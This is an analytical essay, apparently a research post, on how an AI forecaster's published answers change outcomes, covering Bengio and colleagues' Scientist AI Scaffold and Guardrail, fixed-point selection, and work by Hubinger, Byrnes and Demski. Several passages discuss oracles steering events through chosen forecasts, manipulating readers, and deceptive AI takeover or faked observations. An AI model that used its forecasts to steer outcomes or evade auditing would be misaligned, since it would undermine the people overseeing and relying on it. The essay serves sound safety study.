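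Random erasure avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on conditions at the factory. If the device erases one answer in a hundred whether or not the hazard is present, conditioning on the erasure gives 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.008), or 0.2, the same as intervening. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke could write their oracle's target as an ordinary conditional expectation, E(F | E).

However, the condition has to be that the device erased the answer, not just that nobody read it. If the operators also keep withholding answers as before, most unread answers are ones they chose to hide, and conditioning on the answer being unread gives about 0.67.

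In Holtman's planning world, the screen is blank by construction, so its blankness is an intervention and not evidence. The 2025 Scientist AI paper is less clear about whether non-publication is an intervention or a condition. It describes an assumption, and its warning about undefined probabilities applies to conditioning. Counterfactual non-publication is more defensible if the designers use do() to set the answer to unread, because the fact that nobody reads it then carries no information and the problem of undefined probabilities disappears. However, this defense depends on do(), the main tool of the intervention option.

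### Other AI systems in the imagined world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines the same idea for large language models. It treats a model as a predictor that infers the state of the world from observations, mostly text, and then predicts further observations. Users steer the model by supplying observations, such as a news report, and it predicts what else would be observed in a world that contains them. Users can't directly specify that something is true, because any report they supply could be false.

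An obvious approach is to ask the model to predict the world in which people ignore its output. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so the model will infer a reason why they did. The most likely reason might be that a deceptive AI has already taken over, in which case the model would start predicting what that AI would write.

They prefer a version of the random erasure. People commit in advance to ignoring the output if a truly random number generator produces a certain value, and then condition on that value. But the model only has reports of the draw, and a deceptive AI could have rigged the generator or faked the reports. The people in the predicted world might also notice that something very improbable had happened, decide they were in a simulation, and change their behaviour.

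Most of these problems come from conditioning. If the Predictor instead uses do() to set its answer to unread, it doesn't infer a cause for the answer being unread. But do() doesn't remove another problem, which Hubinger and colleagues consider more serious. Even if nobody reads this system's answer, other AI systems may predict what it would have been, and people may read those predictions, so the answer still influences events.

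Armstrong and O'Rourke had warned about a simple case of this. When the device erases one oracle's answer, its users must not take the question to a second oracle. If they do, the first oracle will forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer, but the users wanted to know what would happen if people read neither answer.

Suppose two such oracles serve the town. Each forecasts what will happen if its own answer is erased and the council reads the other's. If the first answers 0.80, a council that reads it will reinforce the dike, so the second should answer 0.10. A council that reads 0.10 will do nothing, so 0.80 is correct for the first. The answers would be equally correct if swapped, and the question doesn't determine which oracle should give which. For the bank, the two oracles could agree on 0.05, 0.50 or 0.95, the three fixed points that erasure was supposed to make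 irrelevant.

Users can avoid consulting a second oracle themselves, but they can't stop other companies from publishing forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the model probably has to predict a world with no powerful AI systems. Users could condition on a disaster that destroys computer chip factories, a long slump in AI research, or even a nuclear war that some AI safety researchers survive. The event doesn't have to actually happen, but the model must assign it a reasonable probability, and it must slow AI down.

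The condition has to be reasonably likely because the model may assign some probability to a superintelligent AI already existing and being able to fake any observation. Suppose that probability is 1 per cent, and the probability of the chip-factory disaster without such an AI is 0.1 per cent. If the hidden AI would be certain to fake reports of the disaster, those reports raise the probability that it exists to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.00099), or about 91 per cent, even though the condition was chosen to remove powerful AI from the imagined world.

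An intervention could remove the other AI systems without this side effect, provided the Predictor's causal model has variables for them. The imagined world would still be very different from the real one. Hubinger and colleagues can accept that, because they mainly want the model to predict what human researchers would discover if they had many years without dangerous AI. But it wouldn't work for someone who wants to know next year's share prices, because some traders already act on AI forecasts and the model would be predicting a market without those forecasts.

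For ordinary forecasts, it is probably better to imagine a world where other systems still publish their answers and only this system's answers, including those from its copies, go unread. The forecast then includes the other systems' influence, as it should. But it becomes hard to interpret when those systems closely resemble this one. If a rival with similar training would publish nearly the same number, withholding one answer changes very little, and the Predictor still has to account for the effects of a forecast almost identical to its own.

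### Forecasting the outcome of each decision

An argument for counterfactual forecasts also comes from outside AI safety. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses public services that use predictions to decide who gets help. The standard method is to predict each person's outcome as accurately as possible and allocate help based on the predictions, but the help changes the outcomes.

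One of their examples draws on a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. An algorithm predicts each patient's risk of dying so that doctors can decide whom to admit to hospital. It rates patients with asthma as low risk because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors used the scores to send low-risk patients home, patients with asthma would lose the care that had kept their risk low.

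In their other example, an employment service predicts who will stay out of work for a long time and has limited places on training courses. Some officials want to reserve the best courses for people at moderate risk because they think places for those at highest risk would be wasted. Others want to give those at highest risk priority. In an earlier analysis of Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that people at high risk had been less likely to get the most effective training, although they stood to gain the most from it. Giving them priority would narrow the gap between men and women without raising long-term unemployment overall. An accurate prediction of who will stay unemployed doesn't reveal the benefit of training them, because if the service refuses them training and they then fail to find work, the prediction appears to have been right.

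Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting what would happen under each available decision, so that people with different aims can argue from the same numbers. They reject looking for predictions that come true once published, because a prediction meant to guide a decision can be accurate and still lead to a bad result. They also reject choosing predictions for their good consequences, because the numbers would then reflect the forecaster's own values, and officials who disagree about the policy's aims couldn't use them to settle anything. They don't object to self-defeating forecasts as such, since people usually hope to prove a prediction of high risk wrong.

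This supports the flood forecast, but not counterfactual non-publication in general. The two approaches give the same answer in the town, because the council does nothing unless somebody warns it, but different answers at the hospital. If the scores stayed unpublished, doctors would keep sending patients with asthma to intensive care, and those patients would keep doing well. A Predictor that assumes non-publication would therefore give them the same low risk scores that make the algorithm dangerous. The doctors need to know how likely a patient is to die if sent home, which is a question about an intervention on the treatment.

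Separate forecasts for each possible decision can also stay correct after publication. The Predictor could estimate the probability of damage as 0.80 if the council leaves the dike alone and 0.10 if the council reinforces it. Publishing both numbers affects the town only through the council's choice, so both stay correct after the council reads them. The house-buyer can use them as soon as she knows how the council voted. The bank has no equivalent of the council, because a run consists of the decisions of thousands of depositors and no single reader can choose among the outcomes.

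## The case for leaving the predictor's answers out of its model

Ordinary forecasting software doesn't represent its own forecasts. A flood model has variables for rainfall, river levels and damage, and its builders rarely consider adding one for the forecast itself. The third option is to build the Scientist AI the same way.

Leaving the answers out can mean two things. The world model may have no variable for them, so that it can represent the river, the dike and the council's vote but not the publication of a 0.8 forecast. Or the answers may appear in the data as ordinary reports by some forecaster who isn't identified as the system in training.

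The Scientist AI's data format would record its published answers as ordinary reports almost by default. If a newspaper prints that a system in Montreal put the town's risk at 0.8, a later training run would treat that as another communication act. It is partly accurate to treat the forecast as somebody else's, since the older Predictor is a different trained network from the new one. But the two networks learned from mostly the same records, so the old forecast adds little information. A model that counts it as an independent analyst's view repeats the mistake that raised the insolvent bank's probability from 0.47 to 0.88. Leaving the answers out of the model prevents that mistake, but also keeps the model from learning how they affected the town.

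### An oracle with no concept of itself

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a case for this option in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). He calls a system self-unaware if its world model gives no special place to the system, its parts or its effects. Such a system would learn by predicting hidden parts of a very large body of data. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from news stories that an AI project was using that machine, but its world model would not connect the project with the system's own computation. To find a cure for cancer, users would run a program that searches the model for the most likely course of events in which somebody discovers one within ten years. The program would write the result to disk and stop, and the users would try the treatment themselves.

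To manipulate its readers, a system has to connect its own outputs with what people do after reading them. Its designers could try to remove every trace of its influence from the data, but Byrnes agreed this would be very hard. He proposed instead to deny the system knowledge of its own outputs, perhaps by flagging some variables in the code as self-knowledge and preventing them from mixing with the world model. The system could then have extensive knowledge of people but no way to select an answer for its effect on them.

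Byrnes wanted an oracle that never reasons about the consequences of its outputs. He thought an AI that picks answers partly for their predicted effects is already an agent, and that its makers would have to get its goals right even if its only goal were to answer questions.

Byrnes also worried about a reasoning error that a system could make without having goals. Suppose users ask a system to name a promising solar-cell material and then feed it articles about whichever material it names. The evidence favours pyrite, but articles about pyrite tend to be confusing, and the system expects confusing articles to be rare. These expectations conflict once the system infers that answering "pyrite" will lead to articles about pyrite. It should then predict a confusing article. But a system that searches for the most coherent overall story might instead lower its estimate of pyrite and answer "hematite",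 because the articles about hematite are clear. It would have chosen its answer because of the articles that followed, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Byrnes conceded that this would be illogical, but he saw no way to guarantee that a learned model would never do it. A model with no variable for its answer can't represent a link between that answer and the articles.

The design by Bengio and colleagues already rules out this error because it doesn't let an intervention change the assessment of the past. The prospect of confusing articles therefore can't count as evidence against pyrite. They regard forecasting the effects of one's own outputs as ordinary prediction, distinct from choosing outputs for their effects. Byrnes's argument works only if a trained network might fail to keep forecasting separate from choosing.

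### How large the error can be

There is also a practical case, which doesn't depend on any view about agents. Most forecasts have little influence on the events they describe. Let f(no forecast) be the probability of the event when nothing is published. For any published answer q,

|q − f(q)| ≤ |q − f(no forecast)| + |f(q) − f(no forecast)|

The first term on the right is ordinary forecasting error, which comes from too little data or a poor model. The second is the forecast's influence. If the Predictor gets the no-forecast probability exactly right, its residual equals this influence, so ignoring the answer's effects adds an error of at most |f(q) − f(no forecast)|.

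For many questions, the published answer has no influence on the outcome. Publishing a probability can't change whether a theorem is true, the temperature at which a compound melts or whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. For other questions, the designers can put an upper bound on the influence without knowing the response function. Suppose there is at most a 3 per cent chance that anybody who can affect the event will act differently because of the answer. If nobody does, the event turns out as it would have anyway, so publishing the answer can't change the event's probability by more than 0.03.

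Errors of this size hardly matter. Under a squared-error score, missing the true probability by some amount adds the square of that amount to the expected loss. An influence of 0.03 therefore adds 0.0009, while answering 0.5 to every question gives a total loss of 0.25 per question. For the town behind the dike, the influence is 0.70 and the added loss is 0.49.

However, the bound covers only the event in the question, and publishing an answer can affect other events. In LawZero's toxin example, publishing 0.55 doesn't change whether the user's steps work, so a model that ignores its own answers loses no accuracy on that question. But publishing it could lead somebody to follow the steps. A model with no variable for its answers can't estimate that danger, so it can't serve as the Guardrail.

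### Retraining on a world that has read the forecasts

The flood case gets worse when the operators retrain the model. Suppose reinforcing the dike means putting up a temporary wall that lasts one season, and every ten years the operators train a new model on only the previous ten years' records. The model has variables for the river and for damage, but none for the wall or its own forecasts.

| Model | Records it learns from | Forecast | What the council does | Resulting risk of damage |
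|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Seasons before any forecast | 0.80 | Reinforces | 0.10 |
| Second | Seasons under the first model | 0.10 | Nothing | 0.80 |
| Third | Seasons under the second model | 0.80 | Reinforces | 0.10 |

Each model describes its own records correctly but is off by 0.70 for the seasons when people use it. The second model is the most dangerous, because using it removes a warning that was working.

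The Scientist AI's designers would keep the old records, which changes the pattern but doesn't fix the problem. If each model learns from all the decades so far, the forecasts run 0.80, 0.45, 0.57, 0.45, 0.52 and so on, approaching the council's threshold of 0.5. In the long run about half of all seasons bring damage, so a forecast near 0.5 looks well calibrated on average, but the risk in any one season is still either 0.80 or 0.10.

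The same procedure can produce a self-fulfilling forecast for a bank. The bank's depositors would run with probability 0.70 if no forecast appeared, and each model is again trained on the latest records only. The first model publishes 0.70, which raises the probability to 0.80. The second publishes 0.80, which raises it to 0.95. The third publishes 0.95 and is exactly right, so its records contain no error that would alert the operators. This is one way that automation can turn a bias in prediction into a matching unfairness in the world, as King and Mertens warn.

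This procedure does not favour the answer that is easiest to get right. The nervous bank, which starts at 0.10, settles at 0.05 by the same steps. *Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a predictor whose outputs affect its data would select whichever self-confirming prediction scores best, but its author later withdrew the argument. A model that gives one such prediction 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent will see outcomes in roughly that mixture and be trained towards it, even if the second is easier to predict. Retraining may not settle at all, depending on the response function, and scoring a model on the outcomes of its own forecasts raises separate questions about incentives.

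### A learner may find itself in its data

The retrained flood model's records also show rivers of the same height causing damage in one decade and not in the next, and nothing the model represents explains the difference. A capable learner would look for a missing cause. If its data include newspapers, it could learn that the council puts up the wall whenever a certain forecaster publishes 0.5 or more. To predict accurately, the model has to include the forecasts its designers left out, at least as ordinary reports.

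More seriously, the model may work out that the forecaster is itself. One commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* pointed out that a system predicting the world often benefits from knowing that it affects the world, and said that nobody knows how to build a capable system without this knowledge. Another doubted that designers could scrub the data well enough. He had worked at a company that removed personal details from advertising data to the legal standard and later found it could still narrow each record down to three people. The Scientist AI's data would be harder to scrub because its format deliberately keeps the source of every claim.

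Byrnes accepted some of this. He conceded that a hypercomputer searching for the simplest program to predict the internet, one of his examples, might well find a program that models itself. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), he wrote that the earlier proposal "wasn't a great post". He also warned against concluding that a learning algorithm will never do something merely because training doesn't encourage it, since the behaviour may be a side effect of something useful, or simple enough to arise by chance.

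*Predictions & Self-awareness* argues that the risk of self-recognition is low. An animal recognises itself in a mirror by matching the reflection to a sense of its own body that evolution provided. A predictor without an inborn sense of self would have nothing to match against the system described in its data.

One reply is that training favours simple models, and a network that predicts the world could save space by using the same machinery for its own predictions and for its model of a famous predictor. But the network could share that machinery without recognising the predictor as itself, just as somebody can assume that two staplers work the same way without concluding that they are one stapler. Sharing does make self-recognition easier, but neither side has experiments that show how often a trained network would recognise itself.

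### The Predict-O-Matic

The trouble may start even if the predictor doesn't recognize itself. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019), listed on LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* page, is about a forecasting machine that was built for accuracy but ends up interfering with the world in ways its makers didn't intend. For example, if it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise.

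John Maxwell answered with a "dualist" Predict-O-Matic, named after the philosophical view that mind and matter are separate. Its world model may contain a machine called the Predict-O-Matic that tends to be right, but it treats that machine like any other object. Maxwell argued that the Predict-O-Matic wouldn't look for self-fulfilling answers by default. To check whether an answer would still be correct once published, it would need that answer as an input, but it is still computing the answer. A stock analyst who rewrites a column after considering how investors will react is taking a step that plain prediction doesn't include.

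A month later, Maxwell described several ways in which the dualist machine could reach such answers anyway, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019). In one, the machine has learned only that a certain forecaster is always right, and it makes predictions by drafting a story of the future and revising it until the parts agree. For the bank that starts at 0.70, the revisions would go as follows:

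1. The draft has the forecaster publishing 0.70, after which a run has probability 0.80. An infallible forecaster would not have published 0.70, so the machine changes the forecast to 0.80.
2. With a forecast of 0.80, a run has probability 0.95. The machine changes the forecast again, to 0.95.
3. With a forecast of 0.95, a run still has probability 0.95. The story is consistent, and the machine answers 0.95.

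If the operators publish this forecast, depositors will very probably rush to withdraw their money. The machine never had to identify itself as the forecaster, which could even be a rival system. When Byrnes asked for details, Maxwell conceded that the outcome wasn't certain, because a revision that fixes one part of a story can spoil another. The revisions would never end in the town's case, because no forecast is consistent with the effects of publishing it.

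Limited computing power provides another route. If the machine simulates the forecaster in detail, the simulated forecaster may simulate another, and so on until some inner copy runs out of memory and returns nothing. The copy above it then predicts a world with no forecast, the next copy predicts a world where people have read that prediction, and each further layer applies the response function again. For this bank, the successive answers are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. For the town, they alternate between 0.80 and 0.10, so whether the town gets a warning depends on whether the number of layers is odd or even.

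A mistaken belief about the forecaster can also become true because the machine holds it. In a version of a case that a reader put to Maxwell, the machine infers from weak evidence that the forecaster always publishes the most alarming number that would prove correct. Asked about the nervous bank, it predicts that the forecaster will publish 0.95, and so answers that a run has probability 0.95. If the machine is the forecaster, its answer confirms the belief. Even a crude model of the forecaster is enough for this to happen, so limiting how detailed the machine's model of itself can be wouldn't prevent it.

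As a remedy, Maxwell suggested asking for predictions on the condition that people ignore the machine's answers, and perhaps those of any similar machine. Byrnes likewise suggested asking how a group with no access to AI oracles would find a cure. Both remedies replace the plain question with counterfactual non-publication.

### When leaving the answers out is defensible

Before deployment, leaving the answers out gives the same numbers as assuming they aren't published, but only the assumption specifies which situation the numbers describe. After a decade of temporary walls, a Predictor that assumes nobody reads its forecast can use the new records as evidence about walls and still answer 0.80. A model that leaves its answers out makes no such assumption, so its answer reflects whatever mixture of warned and unwarned seasons the records contain, and a user can't tell from the number what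 that mixture was.

The third option is therefore sound for questions whose answers are already fixed or that nobody can change, such as the mass of a particle or the date of an eclipse. It is also reasonable when readers could affect the event but would probably change it by much less than the usual forecasting error, provided that earlier answers haven't shaped the training records. Even then, another component has to check how publishing the answer might affect things outside the question.

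Operators can test whether a deployed system influences its own data. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2014) treats this as a problem of causal inference and proposes adding local random noise to the predictions. If later data vary with the noise, and the match isn't due to chance, the predictions must be affecting the data. The paper includes a pilot study on a predictive system in a working search engine. A single test at launch wouldn't be enough for the Scientist AI, because a good forecasting record would attract more readers who act on its answers.

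## Which answer to publish when publishing changes the outcome

A Predictor that treats its published answers as interventions can estimate how likely a bank run would be after any forecast between 0 and 1. Users want one number, so the Scaffold has to pick a point on that curve. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give it a condition to aim for, which they call the performative prediction consistency constraint (Definition 3.41):

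q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

The number q appears on both sides of the constraint. The right side is the Predictor's estimate of the probability of y if the Scaffold publishes q. The constraint holds if that estimate equals q.

The right-hand side is only an estimate of the response function. The constraint makes the published number equal to this estimate, so if the estimate at the chosen q is wrong by 0.02, the published number will be too. An answer that meets the constraint is therefore exactly as accurate as the Predictor's forecast of how readers will react to it.

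### When a consistent answer exists

Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) and Simon's study of how forecasts can draw voters to the leader or the underdog show that a continuous response function always has a fixed point. For a single probability, the proof is short. The difference f(q) − q can't be negative at q = 0, because no probability is below 0, and it can't be positive at q = 1, because no probability is above 1. If f is continuous, the difference is too, so it must equal zero at some q from 0 to 1, where f(q) = q. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present this as a drawing exercise, in which nobody can draw a line from the left side of a square to the right side without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil.

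The nervous bank's response function has three fixed points. The two flat stretches give 0.05 and 0.95, and solving 1.5q − 0.25 = q on the slope between them gives 0.5.

The middle fixed point, 0.5, is unstable. Suppose a forecaster publishes 0.51, works out the probability that results, publishes that next, and keeps going. The forecasts run 0.51, 0.515, 0.5225 and so on, because the slope of 1.5 multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 1.5 each time. After ten rounds the forecast is 0.95, or 0.05 if the forecaster starts from 0.49. The outer two fixed points are stable because the curve is flat around them, so a small error disappears in one round.

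The town behind the dike has no fixed point, because its probability of damage drops from 0.8 to 0.1 at a forecast of 0.5 and never equals the forecast. A self-fulfilling question, where higher forecasts never make the event less likely, always has at least one fixed point, even if the response function jumps, and may have several. A self-defeating question, where higher forecasts never make the event more likely, has at most one, and a jump can remove it, as it does here.

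Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, makes a similar distinction in the philosophy of science. He studies cases in which people change their behaviour because they believe a theory's prediction. For example, wheat growers who expect a glut may plant less wheat and so prevent the glut. Harel argues that self-fulfilling reactions can only help a forecaster, but that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases. He accepts Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 proof as logically sound but questions its assumptions that the predicted quantity has finite bounds and that the response function is defined and continuous everywhere between them. Grunberg and Modigliani thought that these conditions normally hold. Harel thinks they often don't, and he cites an earlier critic who suggested that the theorem may describe no real cases.

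A probability is bounded, but the town's response isn't continuous, so this is the kind of case Harel has in mind. His conclusion applies to the published answer but not to the Predictor, which can still forecast the effect of publishing any number. His claim that self-fulfilling reactions only help is true of accuracy, but it doesn't settle whether to publish 0.05 or 0.95 for the bank.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. The Scientist AI would use a very wide class of data, so its designers can't assume that questions about markets will have consistent answers.

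The Predictor may also find a consistent answer where the world has none. Suppose it assigns equal probability to every council threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Its estimate of the damage probability then falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.1 as the published value rises over that range, and the two are equal at about 0.49. The Scaffold publishes 0.49. The council's real threshold is 0.5, so it does nothing, and the probability of damage stays at 0.8, which is 0.31 above the forecast. The forecast was still honest in the designers' sense, since it matched the posterior, and it would be right on average across many towns whose thresholds really were spread evenly over that range.

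*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) seems to contradict Harel by arguing that forecasters can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, no matter how their predictions influence the data. It draws on outcome indistinguishability, which roughly requires that no test in a chosen set can distinguish the forecasts from what really happens. A forecast can pass such tests without being a fixed point. Suppose the town's forecaster publishes a number just under 0.5 in four seasons out of seven, at random, and 0.5 in the other three. Damage then occurs in (4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1) / 7, or exactly half, of all seasons. A test that pools the two forecasts detects no error, although the lower forecast is off by about 0.3 and the other by 0.4. The town also suffers damage more often than if the forecaster published 0.5 every season, which would keep the risk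 at 0.1.

### Stable answers and optimal answers

In machine learning, the study of these problems began with an earlier paper that is also called *Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). They consider a whole predictive model with parameters θ. Deploying the model produces a distribution of outcomes, D(θ), and a loss function ℓ measures how badly the model predicts an outcome Z. The model's average loss on the outcomes that it helps to produce is its performative risk:

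PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would better predict the outcomes that this model's deployment produced. Retraining a stable model on those outcomes would return the same model.

For a single probability and a squared-error loss, the performative risk of publishing q is

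(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q))

The first term is the square of the residual. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when f(q) is 0.5. A stable answer makes the first term zero, so it is a fixed point. An optimal answer minimises the sum, and it may have a nonzero residual if that makes the event more predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the probability of heads is 0.6 + 0.2(q − 0.5), where q is the forecast probability of heads. The stable forecast is 0.625, which is correct. The optimal forecast is about 0.667, although the probability of heads is then only 0.633. Overstating the chance of heads makes the coin a little more biased, which reduces the expected loss slightly more than the overstatement increases it.

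*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable answer can even have the highest expected loss of any answer, including when the stable point is unique and the loss function is well behaved. At a third bank, the probability of a run is 0.1 + 0.8q. The only stable forecast is 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25. Every other forecast has a lower expected loss, falling to about 0.10 for forecasts close to 0 or 1. But a forecast near 0 would be false, since the probability of a run would still be about 0.1, and it would score well mostly because it had calmed the depositors. This is a good reason for the Scaffold to judge candidates by their residuals rather than by their expected loss, which would favour answers that change the event.

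Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated retraining settles down. Let ε be the most that the outcomes can shift per unit of change in the model. Let γ be a lower bound on how sharply the loss function curves, and β an upper bound on how fast its gradient changes. If

ε < γ / β

then retraining converges to a unique stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. They showed that convergence can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. For squared error on a single probability, γ and β are equal, so the slope of the response function has to stay below 1 in size. The third bank meets this condition, and retraining would take it to 0.5, the forecast with the worst expected loss. The nervous bank doesn't meet it between 0.2 and 0.8, so its final forecast depends on where retraining starts.

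The town also fails the condition, and its forecasts oscillate. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. It has no stable point, but its performative optimum is ½. The town's optimum is also 0.5, because a forecast of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25 whatever happens and every other forecast does worse. Publishing 0.5 gets the dike reinforced. But the forecast with the smallest residual is just under 0.5, and publishing that leaves the dike as it is. Two reasonable measures of accuracy therefore lead to opposite results for the town, and getting the better result depends on where the council's threshold happens to be. If it were 0.6, both measures would favour a number just below it, and the dike would not be reinforced.

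### How the Scaffold chooses

Under Requirement 5.19 of the 2026 paper, the Scaffold must use explicit, audited criteria for every selection it makes. Acceptable criteria include the size of the residual, fit and calibration on the fixed dataset, and the Predictor's estimates of harm. If several fixed points exist, the Scaffold may choose the one with the lowest predicted probability of a harmful event. If none exists, Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing an answer that roughly minimises the residual.

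The search method can determine which fixed point is selected. Bisection, a common method, tests the midpoint of the range and keeps halving the range until it finds a solution. For the nervous bank, it would test 0.5 first and stop there, because 0.5 satisfies the constraint. Repeatedly applying the response function, starting from the no-forecast probability, would instead lead to 0.05, as retraining did. A programmer who chooses between these methods for technical reasons is therefore also choosing how likely the run is.

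The Scaffold can avoid this by checking every candidate. The system stores published answers in binary to a fixed precision. With eight binary digits, there are only 255 possible answers, so the Scaffold can query the Predictor about each one. It needs to allow for rounding, since the closest available answer to 0.05 is 13/256, or about 0.0508. If the Scaffold required candidates to equal the unrounded estimates exactly, it would reject both outer fixed points and keep 0.5, which can be stored exactly.

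After the Scaffold has chosen a candidate q, the Guardrail measures the effect of publishing it in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). For a harmful event H in context c, the change is

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃ = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃ = no prediction))

and the Guardrail withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α. Log-odds make the check sensitive to rare disasters. A rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred adds 2.3, slightly more than a rise from 0.10 to 0.50.

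Let H be the run on the nervous bank. Without a forecast, its probability is 0.10 (logit −2.20). Publishing 0.95 raises the logit by about 5.1, to 2.94, which multiplies the odds of a run by 171. Publishing 0.05 lowers the logit to −2.94, which roughly halves the odds. The table gives the same calculation for the other candidates, with damage to the town as the harmful event in the flood case.

| Published answer | Resulting probability | Residual | Change in log-odds from publishing |
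|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Bank, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | +2.20 |
| Bank, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | +5.14 |
| Town, just under 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Town, 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −3.58 |
| Town, 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −3.58 |

For the bank, all three answers have a residual of zero, so the Scaffold can choose the safest without giving up accuracy. With α = 1, the Guardrail would block any forecast that raised the probability of a run to about 0.23 or more, so of the three, only 0.05 would get through. The order in which the Scaffold tries them still matters. If it tries 0.95 first and the Guardrail blocks it, the depositors hear nothing and the probability of a run is 0.10, twice as high as if the Scaffold had tried 0.05.

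For the town, the criteria conflict. Publishing just under 0.5 gives the smallest residual, about 0.3, but leaves the probability of damage at 0.8. Publishing 0.5 gives a residual of 0.4 but cuts the probability of damage to 0.1. The Guardrail doesn't determine which to publish, because it compares each answer only with silence, and the town is no worse off with a forecast of 0.49 than with none. In the flood, silence carries its own risk. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in Remark 5.10 that their framework assumes withholding an answer is the cautious option, and they say that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

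Requirement 5.19 permits both criteria but doesn't rank them. Putting safety first would save the town, but it would also let the Scaffold publish almost any number that had a good effect. A compromise is to choose the safest answer among those whose residual is within some tolerance of the smallest. The tolerance must be at least 0.1 to allow the forecast of 0.5 that would save the town, but for the third bank, that tolerance allows every possible forecast. The Scaffold would then publish a number close to 0 to keep the depositors calm, although the only consistent forecast is 0.5.

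In the town's case, the Scaffold can avoid the conflict by publishing a separate forecast for each decision the council could make. That doesn't work for the third bank, because no single reader decides what happens.

The Guardrail also checks answers one at a time, and small effects can add up. Suppose α is 0.25 and the Scaffold publishes thirty answers, each of which raises the log-odds of the same disaster by 0.2. Every answer passes, but if the effects add, the log-odds rise by 6, which takes the probability from 0.001 to about 0.29. Bengio and colleagues recognise this. Their safety argument needs the separate assumption that the whole series of guarded answers stays within an overall limit, and they suggest giving the system a risk budget to divide among its answers.

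### Choosing an outcome by choosing a forecast

If several forecasts would each come true if published, whoever picks the forecast also picks what happens. Critics can fairly call this steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say a predictor can do well by learning, which means fitting conditions as they are, or by steering, which means changing conditions to make them easier to predict. They connect steering with digital platforms' power over their users. A Scaffold that picks the safest fixed point also changes what people do, though not in order to make prediction easier.

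An example in the 2026 paper shows that the constraint can leave many forecasts to choose from. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the probability of moving up equals the published forecast as long as the forecast is between ¼ and ¾. Every forecast in that range is a fixed point. Somebody who wanted to move the number from 0 to 100 could publish ¾ whenever it was below 100. The number would rise by half a unit per step on average and reach 100 after about 200 steps, and every forecast would be correct. Bengio and colleagues use the example to show that a Predictor with a certain symmetry could not pursue such a target, but their result applies only to the trained network and doesn't constrain the Scaffold's code.

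An auditor who looked only at the forecasting record would find nothing wrong, because events with a forecast of ¾ would happen about three-quarters of the time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected at a stable point never contradict the model that produced them. The auditor would also have to examine the selection rule and the other answers that the Scaffold could have published.

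Bengio and colleagues accept that choosing what to publish involves some agency, but they reply that the choice is at least made openly. Refusing to choose isn't neutral either, since the nervous bank has a 0.10 chance of a run if nothing is published, and publishing a forecast of 0.05 would halve that chance. Openness is a strong reply to the worry that an AI might pursue hidden goals through its forecasts, because people can test a written rule before they use it and object if they dislike the results.

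A rule that prefers the safest fixed point is a weaker reply to the question of who should choose. For the bank whose depositors would run with probability 0.70 if no forecast appeared, the rule publishes 0.05, and the run almost certainly doesn't happen. If the bank is sound, nearly everybody benefits. If it is insolvent, depositors who would have got their money out may leave it there and lose it later. Whether the rule takes that loss into account depends on which harmful event the designers specified. Bengio and colleagues call identifying the right event a very difficult normative question and leave it open.

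Auditing the rule also doesn't check the estimates it uses. Suppose the Predictor wrongly estimates that publishing any forecast up to 0.2 would give the nervous bank a 0.30 chance of a run. The low fixed point then disappears from the Scaffold's list, leaving only 0.50 and 0.95. With α = 1 the Guardrail would block both, so the system would publish nothing rather than set off a panic. That protection depends on the Predictor's other estimates being right, and they come from the same network that made this error.

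Choosing among fixed points is therefore steering in the ordinary sense, and the requirement makes that steering accountable but does not remove it. Bengio and colleagues intend the requirement only to be sufficient for their paper's analysis, and leave it to future work to establish what every acceptable Scaffold would need.

### Two definitions of the published number

The paper's safety theorem may not describe a system that publishes fixed points. In Definition 5.9, which introduces the Guardrail's comparison, q is the number that the Scaffold has chosen as an exact or approximate solution to the consistency constraint. In Definition 5.11, which describes the guarded system, q is instead Q(y | x), the Predictor's plain answer, with no do() in the question. The guarded system publishes q if q passes the check and otherwise publishes nothing. Under the theorem, whether a Predictor counts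 as dangerous depends on what this guarded system would do.

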